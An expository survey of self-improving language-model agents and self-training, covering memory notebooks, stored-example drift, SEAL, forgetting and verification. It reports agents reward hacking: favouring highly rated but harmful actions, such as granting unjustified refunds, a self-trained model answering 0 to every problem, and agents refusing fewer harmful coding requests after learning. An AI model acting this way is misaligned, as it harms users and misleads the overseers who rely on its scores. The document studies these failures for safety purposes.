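*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents ACE, a design that divides the work among three roles. The Generator attempts a task with the notebook in its prompt. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and extracts lessons. The Curator turns these lessons into short new entries in the notebook. In the main experiments one language model played all three roles, so the Generator was not learning from a stronger model.

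Each entry is a bullet with an identifier, a short text and two counters. The text might describe a strategy, a fact about the subject or a common mistake. When the Generator works on a new task, it marks the bullets that helped and those that misled it, and each bullet's counters keep the totals. Ordinary program code then adds the new bullets to the list, so the older ones keep their exact wording. The code also compares embeddings to find and remove near-duplicates.

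The counters resemble the evidence counts in NARS, but the evidence is weaker. A NARS rule gains support when its prediction comes true, whereas an ACE bullet gains support when the model marks it as helpful, and after a success the model may well mark a bullet that made no difference. It is also unclear what happens to bullets with many harmful marks, because the pruning step that Zhang and colleagues describe removes duplicates instead.

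### What ACE gained

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications, such as email and a file system, in which an agent writes code to carry out requests. The table gives the average of four success rates, in percent, for agents using the model DeepSeek-V3.1. GEPA is a method that repeatedly rewrites a single prompt, and Dynamic Cheatsheet is an earlier notebook system.

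| Method | Learns from | Sees correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | | | 42.4 |
| GEPA | Training tasks | Yes | 46.4 |
| ACE | Training tasks | Yes | 59.4 |
| ACE | Training tasks | No | 57.2 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Test tasks, one by one | No | 51.9 |
| ACE | Test tasks, one by one | No | 56.1 |
| ACE | Training tasks, then test tasks | No | 59.5 |

Agents that learned from the test tasks attempted each task before learning from it, so every score comes from tasks that were new to the agent. Zhang and colleagues report that ACE leads Dynamic Cheatsheet by 7.6 points, but this figure uses the last row of the table, where ACE had already practised on the training tasks. They mention no such practice for Dynamic Cheatsheet. When ACE also goes without this practice, it leads by 4.2 points.

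ACE also kept most of its gain when Zhang and colleagues simplified the design. Without the Reflector or repeated passes over the training tasks, it scored 55.1, which is 12.7 points above the agent with no memory, compared with 17 points for the full design. Keeping detailed notes probably mattered more than having a separate role to reflect on them.

ACE did not need correct answers on AppWorld because the environment supplies reliable feedback. Code either runs or produces an error. On FiNER, a test in which the model assigns one of 139 labels to items in financial reports, a wrong label produces no error. The model alone scored 70.7 percent. ACE raised this to 78.3 percent when it saw the correct answers in training, but only to 71.1 percent when it did not. When ACE learned from the test items without answers, the notebook lowered accuracy to 67.3 percent, below the model's score alone.

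Occasional bad lessons did little damage to ACE. Zhang and colleagues instructed a Reflector to supply harmful lessons at regular intervals while ACE learned FiNER with access to the answers. One harmful lesson every five steps lowered the score from 78.3 to 76.1 percent. The score fell below the model's unaided score only when every step included a harmful lesson, which lowered it to 66.7 percent. The experiment did not test a Reflector that makes the same plausible mistake each time.

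ACE learned AppWorld with 39 million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 204 million for GEPA. But the notebook increased the input for each test task from about 172,000 tokens to 366,000. Much of this repeated text takes little computation because the computer can reuse earlier calculations. Some tasks need less detail, and Zhang and colleagues give the example of a number puzzle for which one reusable rule may be enough.

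*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), a successor to ACE, also makes the procedure for writing notes revisable. It treats ACE's three roles as one option among many and lets an agent develop others. Its notebooks range from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens. The paper reports 13.6 times faster training than ACE and higher accuracy, but that accuracy was measured on the training tasks, not on held-out ones.

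### A notebook that collapsed

ACE adds bullets one at a time because a model that rewrites its whole notebook after every task can reduce it to a short summary and lose accuracy. Zhang and colleagues observed this in a run of Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld. At step 60, the notebook held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next step, the model replaced the notebook with a 122-token summary, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent had scored without a notebook.

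The full notebook had raised the agent's score by 3 points, and the collapse lowered it by 9.6, so the agent did worse with the summary than with no notes. The summary's few general remarks may have distracted it without providing anything useful. This single case shows that a collapse can happen, but not how often.

A saved copy, like the one in Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, would have let the system go back to step 60. ACE instead makes such damage less likely, because the model never has to rewrite everything in a single step. A backup would still be useful, because a model can damage a list of bullets one entry at a time.

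### How stored mistakes spread

Some agents store complete examples instead of lessons. Each record contains an earlier task and what the agent did, and the agent uses the most similar records as examples for new tasks. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents, all running mainly on GPT-4o mini. The first writes code to answer questions about medical records, the second plans the path of a self-driving car, and the third identifies attacks on a computer network.

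The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. It helps when the stored output was right. If it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error, and if the new output is also stored, the agent has two bad examples instead of one for the next similar task.

To check that stored errors caused the damage, Xiong and colleagues compared the driving agent with a version that retrieved the same examples, but with the correct paths instead of the agent's own. The version with correct paths did better immediately, and the gap kept widening when the agent stored everything or when another language model decided what to store.

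The table shows success rates in percent for different ways of managing the store.

| What enters the store | What leaves it | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | Nothing | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Outputs a language model approves | Nothing | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Outputs a language model approves | Records with poor results | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
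| Outputs that match the correct answer | Nothing | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Outputs that match the correct answer | Records with poor results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Storing everything was worse than learning nothing for all three agents, though only slightly for network attacks. Checking outputs against the correct answer gave the best results. Xiong and colleagues used this check as a proxy for a careful human reviewer, who would be expensive to employ after every task.

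Deleting records helped all three agents only when the evaluator was reliable. The system deleted a record if the agent had retrieved it more than a set number of times and the average result was poor. When results were checked against correct answers, all three agents' scores rose. When a language model judged the results, the medical agent gained slightly, but the driving agent lost 3 points and the network agent lost more than 7, because the system deletes good examples when the judge wrongly rates good work as bad.

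Part of the benefit came from removing records that were poor examples for other tasks. Xiong and colleagues found that the deleted medical records had resembled the new tasks about as much as the surviving ones did, but had led to much less similar outputs. Deletion is still imprecise, because the medical agent retrieves four records at a time and all four are judged by the same result. A good record that is often retrieved with a bad one could therefore be deleted.

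A second rule deleted records that the agent had rarely retrieved in a recent period. Using both rules with the correct answers cut the medical store from 1,012 records to 248 while accuracy rose to 42.9 percent. Under the published formula, the system deletes a record only if it fails both tests. But the combined store was smaller than either rule left on its own, so the system probably deleted records that failed either test.

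### When lessons weaken refusals

These studies measured whether agents completed their tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked whether learning also changes how safely an agent behaves. They tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises its past attempts as strategies, using the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent had spent three rounds learning from the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, they gave it requests for harmful programs from the RedCode-Gen test.

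| | Before learning | With learned strategies | With strategies and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Produced the harmful program | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The strategies came from ordinary bug repairs, and nobody had tried to make the agent less safe. The model probably refused less often because pages of advice on completing coding tasks led it to treat any request as another task to complete. But the comparison was with an empty memory, so any long text about programming might have had the same effect. A warning to treat memories as references rather than rules (last column) restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

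### Pleasing the score at the user's expense

Shao and colleagues also studied agents that remember how people rated their past actions. They used AgentNet's memory system, which stores successful and failed attempts and retrieves the relevant ones. They wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance and gave them to seven language models. Each case contained a history of actions and ratings, followed by a new request.

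Models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best past ratings in more than 60 percent of cases, even though it harmed the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested breathing deeply. Gemini 2.5 Pro made such harmful choices most often and GPT-5 least often. Without the memories, no model gave an unsafe response.

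This is reward hacking through an overly general rule. Reassurance may deserve its good ratings when a patient is anxious, but the ratings don't show when reassurance was the right response. The warning to treat memories as references lowered the average rate of unsafe responses from 71.8 to 51.4 percent. Because Shao and colleagues wrote the histories themselves, these figures measure how readily models follow a misleading record but don't measure how often agents would accumulate one.

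In a separate simulation, the record developed by itself as a customer-service agent using AgentNet's memory and the model Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds. Shao and colleagues gave the agent ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its safety stayed stable until it collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

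The collapse at round 60 therefore occurred in the customer-service simulation, not in SE-Agent, whose refusals Shao and colleagues measured only before and after learning. (The Dynamic Cheatsheet notebook also collapsed after step 60, but this is a coincidence.) With ten test requests, each one changes the measured rate by 10 percentage points, and a single history can't show how often one refund would have this effect. But the logs show a plausible cause, which is rare in studies of drift. A designer who checked this agent every 50 rounds would have approved it ten rounds before the collapse.

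### Self-training, tools and workflows

Changes to the weights also made models less safe, but more gradually. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on self-generated tasks, including several from the Absolute Zero project. All of them became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. In one run of 200 training steps, safety declined steadily. SEAgent, an agent that operates computers, lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. Brief safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level.

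An agent can also store its experience as tools. In 25 pairs of tasks, agents wrote a small program for a harmless job and could later reuse it in a task where security mattered. For example, a program that unpacks archives might receive one designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, an average of 65.5 percent of these second tasks ended unsafely, either because the program had a flaw or because the agent used a sound program carelessly.

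The last experiment used an automated search to find a better way to organise a coding agent's work. The winning arrangement generated three answers and combined or chose among them. With it, the agent refused only 5.6 percent of harmful requests, down from 36.3 percent, even though the arrangement looked harmless. The selection step tended to pick the more detailed answer, which is often the most dangerous one when the request is to write malicious software.

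### MemEvoBench

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard test for agents whose memories contain misleading entries. In 108 cases, the agent gives advice; these cover 36 types of risk in seven domains: healthcare, mental health, finance, food safety, privacy, transport and customer service. In another 83 cases, the agent carries out tasks with tools such as email. Most of the misleading entries are largely accurate but leave out a warning or generalise too far, as in a note that coffee cured a headache.

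Each case has three rounds with different questions about the same risk, and the agent's answers go into its memory. In one version, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and criticises cautious answers. A language model judges whether each response is unsafe. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe responses, calculated from the published results for nine models. (Three of the averages in the paper's text don't match its own table.)

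| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, no feedback | 76.2 | 77.5 | 75.2 |
| Advice, biased feedback | 76.2 | 84.2 | 85.5 |
| Tool tasks, no feedback | 75.6 | 81.6 | 84.3 |
| Tool tasks, biased feedback | 74.5 | 85.6 | 90.1 |

By the third round, biased feedback had made the agents less safe by about 10 points for advice and 6 for tool tasks. This comparison is fair because the questions are the same in both versions. Comparing one round with the next is less informative because the later questions may be harder. Even without memory, Qwen3-32B gave unsafe advice in 50.5 percent of cases in the first round and 71.7 percent in the second.

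The same control weakens the results for tool tasks. The two models that Xie and colleagues tested on these tasks without memory were about as unsafe as they were with it. The tasks seem hard to do safely in any case, so the high percentages are weak evidence about the effect of memory. Misleading memories clearly mattered for advice, since Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe advice in 27.3 percent of first-round cases without memory and 67 percent with it.

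Safety instructions lowered the rate of unsafe advice in the first round from 76.2 to 55.5 percent. Xie and colleagues also gave agents a tool for correcting misleading memories before answering, which lowered the rate to 38.3 percent. For advice, this version also included a web search, so some of the improvement may come from looking up the facts. But with biased feedback, the rate for agents with the correction tool rose to 49.9 percent by the third round.

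### Drift and the SSGM proposal

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of memory drift in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*. In semantic drift, repeated summaries distort a fact. For example, "likes mildly spicy food" becomes "likes spicy food", then "loves very spicy food", and the agent eventually recommends ghost-pepper wings to the user. Procedural drift affects methods, as when an agent finds a complicated workaround for a simple problem and keeps using it. In goal drift, accumulated biases in the memory pull the agent away from its original instructions.

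Lam and colleagues measure semantic drift by comparing the memory with a reference record:

drift = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K)),

where M is the current memory, K the reference record, E the embedding and sim the cosine similarity. Ideally K would be the truth. In practice it is a log of everything the agent originally observed, to which the system can add but which it can never edit.

The Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM) framework places controls between the agent and its memory store. Before a new entry is stored, a checker compares it with a set of protected core facts and rejects it if it contradicts them. When the agent searches its memory, a filter excludes entries that the current user has no right to see, that lack a trusted source or that are out of date. At regular intervals, the system also corrects the working memory against the original log.

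The filter for stale entries could cause lock-in. It gives each entry a weight that falls with the time since the agent last retrieved it. Suppose the weight is e^(−t/30) after t days and the filter blocks entries below 0.1. A note on how to file the annual tax return would be blocked after 69 days without use, and the agent could then no longer retrieve it to restore its weight. Lam and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the checker, which may reject a legitimate change, such as a user's new address, because it conflicts with an established fact.

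The paper also gives a theorem that limits how far the agent's memory can drift from the truth. If each update adds at most ε of drift, T updates add at most T × ε. If the system corrects the memory every N updates, drift can't exceed about N × ε plus the error left after a correction. With ε at 0.01 and a correction every 20 updates, the limit is 0.2 plus that remaining error, however long the agent runs. The theorem assumes that each correction brings the memory back to within a fixed distance of the truth, which is the hardest part of the problem. For an uncorrected memory, T × ε is only an upper limit, so the theorem doesn't prove that the memory would drift that far.

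Lam and colleagues call SSGM a conceptual framework, and they did not build or test it. They list three hypotheses for future experiments: that the controls limit drift, that the controls reduce leaks between users, and that checking every entry slows the agent down.

Their drift measure could also miss serious errors. Embeddings mainly capture a text's topic, which is the same for "take this medicine with food" and "never take this medicine with food". In a large memory, even replacing a whole note can have little effect on the measure. Suppose a memory's embedding is the average of the embeddings of its 100 notes, all equally long and unrelated to one another. If one note is replaced with another unrelated one, the similarity is still 0.99 and the drift only 0.01. Harmless rewording throughout the memory could produce a larger value.

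The customer-service agent's log contained a real refund followed by a real high rating. A note that refunds earn high ratings would have summarised that log accurately, so even a perfect measure of distance from the log would not have revealed the problem, and correcting the memory against the log would have left the note in place.

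## Language models that train on their own lessons

The customer-service agent kept its lesson about refunds as text, so a person who found it could have deleted it. A model can also learn a lesson by changing its weights. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, slightly changes many weights that also affect answers on other subjects. The hypothesis store then has no separate entry for the lesson, so nobody can read it or count how often it helped, and nobody can delete it without changing anything else. People usually find out what the model has learned by asking it questions.

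A lesson trained into the model's weights takes up no room in the prompt, and the model doesn't have to search for it. Ren and colleagues also consider weight updates a more stable way to consolidate experience, but experiments with many updates in a row give reason to doubt this.

### How SEAL writes its own training text

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) describe SEAL, a system in which a model learns to write its own training text. SEAL has an inner and an outer loop.

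In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of the passage's implications, called a self-edit. If the passage says "the bridge opened in 1932, two years late", the model might write "the bridge was supposed to open in 1930". The system fine-tunes the model on the passage and the list, then tests the model on questions about the passage without showing the passage again. This fine-tuning keeps the original weights fixed and trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights whose effect is added to that of the original weights.

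The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. Because results vary between runs, the system fine-tunes three fresh copies of the model on each self-edit. For each passage, it selects the self-edit that led to the most correct answers. It then discards the copies and trains the original model to write self-edits like the 50 it selected. One round takes 750 fine-tuning runs, or about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds.

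The outer loop assigns credit to each self-edit as a whole. If a list of nine useful statements and one false one beats the other four lists, the loop reinforces all ten statements.

### What SEAL gained

Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL with the model Qwen2.5-7B on 200 new passages and 974 questions about them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model learned each passage separately, starting afresh each time, and when it learned all 200 in one training run.

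| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and implications, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and implications, after the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing. Adding the model's own list of implications raised its score by about 6 points, and the outer loop raised it by another 7. With 200 passages, the outer loop added less than 3 points. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 on single passages is about seven questions, so the two are best treated as tied. Some of the outer loop's benefit may come from longer, more detailed lists, since asking for longer lists also raised scores. But the outer loop raised scores by a similar amount when the model was already asked for longer lists.

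The second experiment used puzzles from ARC, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The self-edit was a choice of training settings, such as whether to add rotated copies of the examples and how fast to learn. After outer-loop training on 11 puzzles, a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, proposed five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles. Of these 40, 29 (72.5 percent) led to a correct solution, compared with 20 percent before the outer-loop training and none when the model was given the examples without fine-tuning.

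Zweiger and colleagues had chosen the eight puzzles because the model could solve them with good settings, and one fixed configuration designed by people solved all eight. The model therefore needed to learn only one good configuration. The result shows that the outer loop can find one, but 72.5 percent is not an estimate of the share of ARC puzzles that SEAL can solve.

### Why later updates eroded earlier ones

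In both experiments, the model never had to keep one update while making the next. Zweiger and colleagues also had SEAL learn eight passages in sequence, which is few for a system meant to keep learning. After each update, they repeated the questions about the earlier passages. Accuracy on those passages gradually declined, though SEAL did not collapse completely. This loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on something new is called catastrophic forgetting.

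The reward did not discourage forgetting. In its basic form, it is 1 if fine-tuning on a self-edit improves the model's answers about the current passage, and 0 otherwise. Suppose one self-edit raises the number of correct answers about the current passage from one to four, but the model loses ten correct answers about older passages. Another raises the number to three, and the model forgets nothing. SEAL selects the first. Training also never exposed the model to the problem, because the system discarded every fine-tuned copy before a later lesson could make it forget an earlier one.

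Zweiger and colleagues suggested penalising such losses, and Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, did so. Their system, SCoL, takes its training text from a model that SEAL had trained, and learns to choose which of the network's 28 layers to update. Its reward is

accuracy on the current passage − λ × average loss of accuracy on earlier passages,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over a sequence of 100 passages.

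| Method | Just after learning each passage | On earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| SEAL's procedure | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| SCoL without the penalty (λ = 0) | 34.3 | 14.6 |
| SCoL with the penalty (λ = 1) | 35.4 | 20.5 |
| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.8 | 20.1 |

The penalty saved almost 6 points, which supports the explanation that SEAL's reward left something out. However, always updating the last ten layers preserved nearly as much, with no need to learn where to update. After studying 100 passages, the model trained with SCoL also answered fewer questions about them correctly than the untrained model did.

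### Forgotten facts that leave traces

The form of the training text also matters. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model 20 invented facts one after another, for example that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the model ended up answering only 1 percent of questions about the earlier facts correctly. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46 percent correctly.

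A further experiment separated the effect of how the model learned a fact from the effect of how it learned the next ten. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the earlier one by 37.6 points, while using them for the earlier fact made no clear difference. So a designer probably can't protect an important lesson just by teaching it more carefully, because whether the model retains it depends on the lessons it writes later.

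A forgotten fact can also leave a trace in the model. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition, but still gave the statement of that fact a higher probability than before training. It typically kept 69 percent of the original increase. A false lesson could therefore seem to have disappeared while part of it remained in the weights.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

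SEAL needs questions with known answers for every passage it trains on. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions, in which case it would partly evaluate itself. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong when a model supplies its own answers.

The model attempts each mathematics problem 32 times. The training program treats the most common final answer as correct and gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that reached it and 0 to the rest. This can work well at first. If the model is right 40 percent of the time and its mistakes are scattered over many answers, the most common answer is usually right, and training makes it more frequent. But if 40 percent of the attempts share a mistake and only 30 percent are right, training reinforces the mistake. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves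 that, under idealised training, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1 whether or not that answer is correct.

Shafayat and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B train itself on three sets of problems, then tested it on other competition problems. At its best, the model scored about twice as high as before training. With two of the training sets, it matched a model trained with the correct answers. With the third, a harder set of about 17,400 problems called DAPO, the two models improved at a similar rate until the self-trained one peaked after 400 to 600 steps. Its accuracy then collapsed, while the model trained with correct answers kept improving.

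The reward rose suddenly as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This is reward hacking, because the reward measures how often the model's answers agree, and identical answers always do. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. It also answers 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel, and receives full reward for both. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three models under the same kind of reward.

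The collapse did not occur when Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on just the 30 problems of one competition. They suggest that the model soon settles on an answer to each problem and then stops learning. The training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem, so once all 32 attempts agree, they earn the same reward and the weights stop changing. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the attempts differ, and the model can easily make them agree by giving the same answer to every problem.

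Two changes to the training prevented the collapse in tests. The first was to take the majority answers from the original model and keep them fixed, which made training much more stable with comparable performance. The fixed answers differ from problem to problem, and the model can't alter them by changing itself, so answering 0 to everything no longer earns a high reward. However, some of the fixed answers are wrong, and the model can't correct them. The second change was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, where majority answers are more often right. This prevented the collapse over three passes through the data.

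### Feedback from an outside check

A proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, and a program test runs the code to see what it does. Neither depends on the model's other answers, so a model can't earn a reward just by repeating itself. The model trained with correct answers improved steadily, which is good evidence for this kind of feedback, although that experiment compared final answers with a stored list instead of using a proof checker. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers have not settled when training without such a check works.

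Even an outside check catches only the problems it tests for. A proof checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem if someone mistranslated the problem, and a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. SEAL's questions had reference answers from outside the model, but the questions covered only the current passage. The Absolute Zero models that became less safe in Shao and colleagues' tests had also checked their answers by running code.

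### Replay and smaller steps

The most direct protection against forgetting is replay, which mixes examples of old tasks into the new training data. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) taught a model to classify the opinions in Chinese texts and measured its accuracy on four other tasks that were in neither the training data nor the replay. Without replay, accuracy on those tasks fell by an average of 4.3 points. It rose by 0.9 points with real examples of four different old tasks, and by 1.1 points with examples written by a frozen copy of the old model. Performance on the new task improved by almost 28 points in all three cases.

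Smaller experiments with other models had similar results. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), self-written replay completely prevented forgetting in a tiny model that learned four tasks, such as adding and sorting, in sequence. *InstructReplay* (2026) reports that when a model learned new facts with replay, no general benchmark score fell by more than 3 points on average, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores by at least 28 points on each benchmark that required written answers.

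Replay is less attractive when the amount of training is fixed, because replay examples take the place of new ones. When Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 new examples with replay examples written by the model itself, the largest drop in score on another task shrank from 1.6 to 0.7 points, but the gain on the new task, medical questions, also fell, from 1.2 to 0.5. These are averages of only two runs. Replay also preserves the old model's mistakes. If a new lesson is meant to correct an old belief, examples that repeat the belief work against the lesson and could lock the belief in.

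Another remedy is to limit how far each update moves the weights. Cho and colleagues compared five learning rates on the opinion task. At the lowest rate, a smaller model gained 12 points and kept 97 percent of its previously correct answers on other tasks. At the highest, which was 100 times higher, it lost 2 points on the new task and kept only 33 percent of those answers. Slower learning can therefore improve both learning and retention, although the gains at the rates in between were irregular. *Forgetting in Language Models* instead limits changes in the model's predictions on old data, which caused the least forgetting of the methods it compared.

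Restricting where the updates go is less promising. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) confines them to a bounded part of the weights, and after four batches of 500 facts, the model's recall of the first batch had fallen to 31 percent of its original level. O'Neill and colleagues gave each fact its own adapter and trained the adapters to overlap as little as possible. The model then answered 46.7 percent of the harder questions about earlier facts, compared with 44.4 percent for separate adapters without this constraint and 45.6 percent when they merged each adapter into the model. The adapters had hardly overlapped to begin with, so overlap was probably not the main cause of the forgetting.

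### Gates and saved versions

A system can also test each update before accepting it. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) adds such a test, called a gate, to SEAL's code. If an update lowers accuracy on earlier passages by more than 7 points, the gate rejects the update or scales it down until it passes. After eight updates, the model scored an average of 5 points higher per passage than the untrained model. The gain was 2.7 points with a gate based on the model's confidence and 1.9 with one based on changes in its word probabilities.

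For each gate, these figures come from the better of two evaluations. In the other evaluation, which used a stricter limit, the gate based on word probabilities left the model 2.5 points worse than before training. Hoy and Celik report no run without a gate, so their results can't show how much forgetting the gates prevented. The accuracy gate rejected no updates but scaled down about half of them.

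*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) defines a gate that also accounts for uncertainty. The gate rejects an update if any protected ability is too likely to fall by more than a set amount. Suppose an update is expected to lower the model's arithmetic score by 1 point, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The probability of losing more than 3 points is then about 16 percent, so a gate with a 5 percent limit would reject the update.

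If a harmful update gets through, the system can return to a saved version of the weights. Shafayat and colleagues used this method to counter the collapse on DAPO. They set aside 1 percent of the problems with correct answers and chose the saved version that scored best on them. That version was also close to the best on the other tests, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all of them.

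Going back to an earlier saved version removes every later lesson along with the bad one, much as Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm undoes its most recent changes first. Suppose a SEAL model has learned 40 passages when someone discovers that the twelfth was false. The version saved after the eleventh doesn't contain the error, but it also lacks the 28 good passages that followed. If the system has kept its self-edits as text, it can train on those 28 again. This would take 14 to 21 minutes, since SEAL needs 30 to 45 seconds to train on and test each self-edit.

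## Verifying what the system has learned

Restoring a saved version of a model can remove a false lesson, but only if someone has found out that the lesson is false. To check a self-revising system, a tester has to examine individual entries, the behaviour of the whole store, and the rule that will revise the store in future. A good result for one of these does not show that the others are sound.

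### Entries, stores and revision rules

Suppose an agent that pays bills has learned two notes. The first is "if the payment service does not reply, send the request again", which is safe because the service ignores a second request with the same reference number. The second is "give every request a new reference number", which keeps the service from confusing two different bills. Each note is correct alone, but an agent that follows both resends an unanswered request under a new number, and the customer pays twice if the first request went through.

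Tests can reveal this fault only if they use both notes together and a reply goes missing after a successful payment. If that happens once in 1,000 payments, 300 test payments have a 74 percent chance of missing it. Nobody can test every combination. After pruning, the medical agent's store in Xiong and colleagues' study still held 248 records, which form 30,628 pairs and about 2.5 million groups of three.

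An agent can also behave well with false entries in its store if the errors cancel out, and removing one of them can make its behavior worse. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that the office clock is an hour slow and that the office closes an hour later than the sign says. It still arrives on time. If someone deletes only the false note about the clock, the agent thinks it has an extra hour and arrives late.

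A store that works as a whole may later stop working. Suppose the payment agent has only the note about resending and passes every test, and its revision rule keeps any note that raises the number of completed payments. A double payment counts as two completed payments, so once the agent writes the harmful second note, it will keep it.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for neural networks. Evidence that one trained model is better does not show that the procedure that trained it is better. To test the procedure, researchers have to run it many times with fresh randomness, counting each complete run as one observation. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, so 300 runs would cost about $6.6 million. A proof about the revision rule would avoid this expense, but the obstacle from Löb's theorem applies when the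 system's successors reason as it does.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a frozen version of a store passes 300 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, it would pass all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. A tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

This limit holds only for tasks like those in the test. Testing the agent on 300 electricity bills reveals little about how it handles refunds. The tests must also be independent. If they consist of ten problems, each worded 30 ways, and the agent always gets every version of a problem right or every version wrong, the tester has only ten observations. If the agent passes all ten, the upper limit on its failure rate is 26 percent.

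The limit also applies only to the version that took the tests. Suppose the system rewrites its store after every 30 tests and passes all 300. The result limits the average failure rate of the ten versions to about 1 percent. But the latest version has passed only 30 tests, so its failure rate could be as high as 9.5 percent, and the next version will not have been tested at all.

### Why the winner's score is too high

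A system that tries many variants and keeps the one with the best score will usually overestimate how well that variant performs. Suppose 100 variants all truly succeed 50 percent of the time, and the system tries each on 50 tasks. Each score has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and the best of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best variant will therefore score about 68 percent in the test, then about 50 percent on new tasks. With 500 tasks per variant, the best score would still be about 56 percent.

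The search is still useful if the variants really differ. Suppose their true success rates also vary around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 7 points. The winner will then score about 75 percent but have a true rate of about 62 percent. The system has found an unusually good variant but overestimated its success rate.

Wu and colleagues saw a small case of selection inflating a score when they trained an image classifier. They tried three learning rates for further training and chose the model that did best on their development images, where it beat its predecessor by 0.43 percentage points. On 25,000 random draws from a separate set of images, the gain disappeared (−0.02 points), so they kept the old model. An earlier change had improved the score by 11.7 points on the development images and 11.9 on the separate set. Selection inflates scores by a limited amount, so it matters most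 when real gains are small.

### Reusing one test set

The overestimate can grow when a system uses old test results to design its next variant, because it can then learn chance patterns in the test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They gave each of 20,000 cases a random yes-or-no label and 10,000 random attributes, so there was nothing to learn. They used half of the cases for training and held out the other half. They kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Because they had used the held-out set to choose the attributes, the classifier's accuracy was over 63 percent on that set but only 50 percent on new data.

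Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that controls the learner's access to the held-out data. The learner submits a hypothesis, and Thresholdout compares its average scores on the training and held-out sets. If the scores are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with some random noise. After it has returned a set number of these noisy scores, it stops answering. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false gain.

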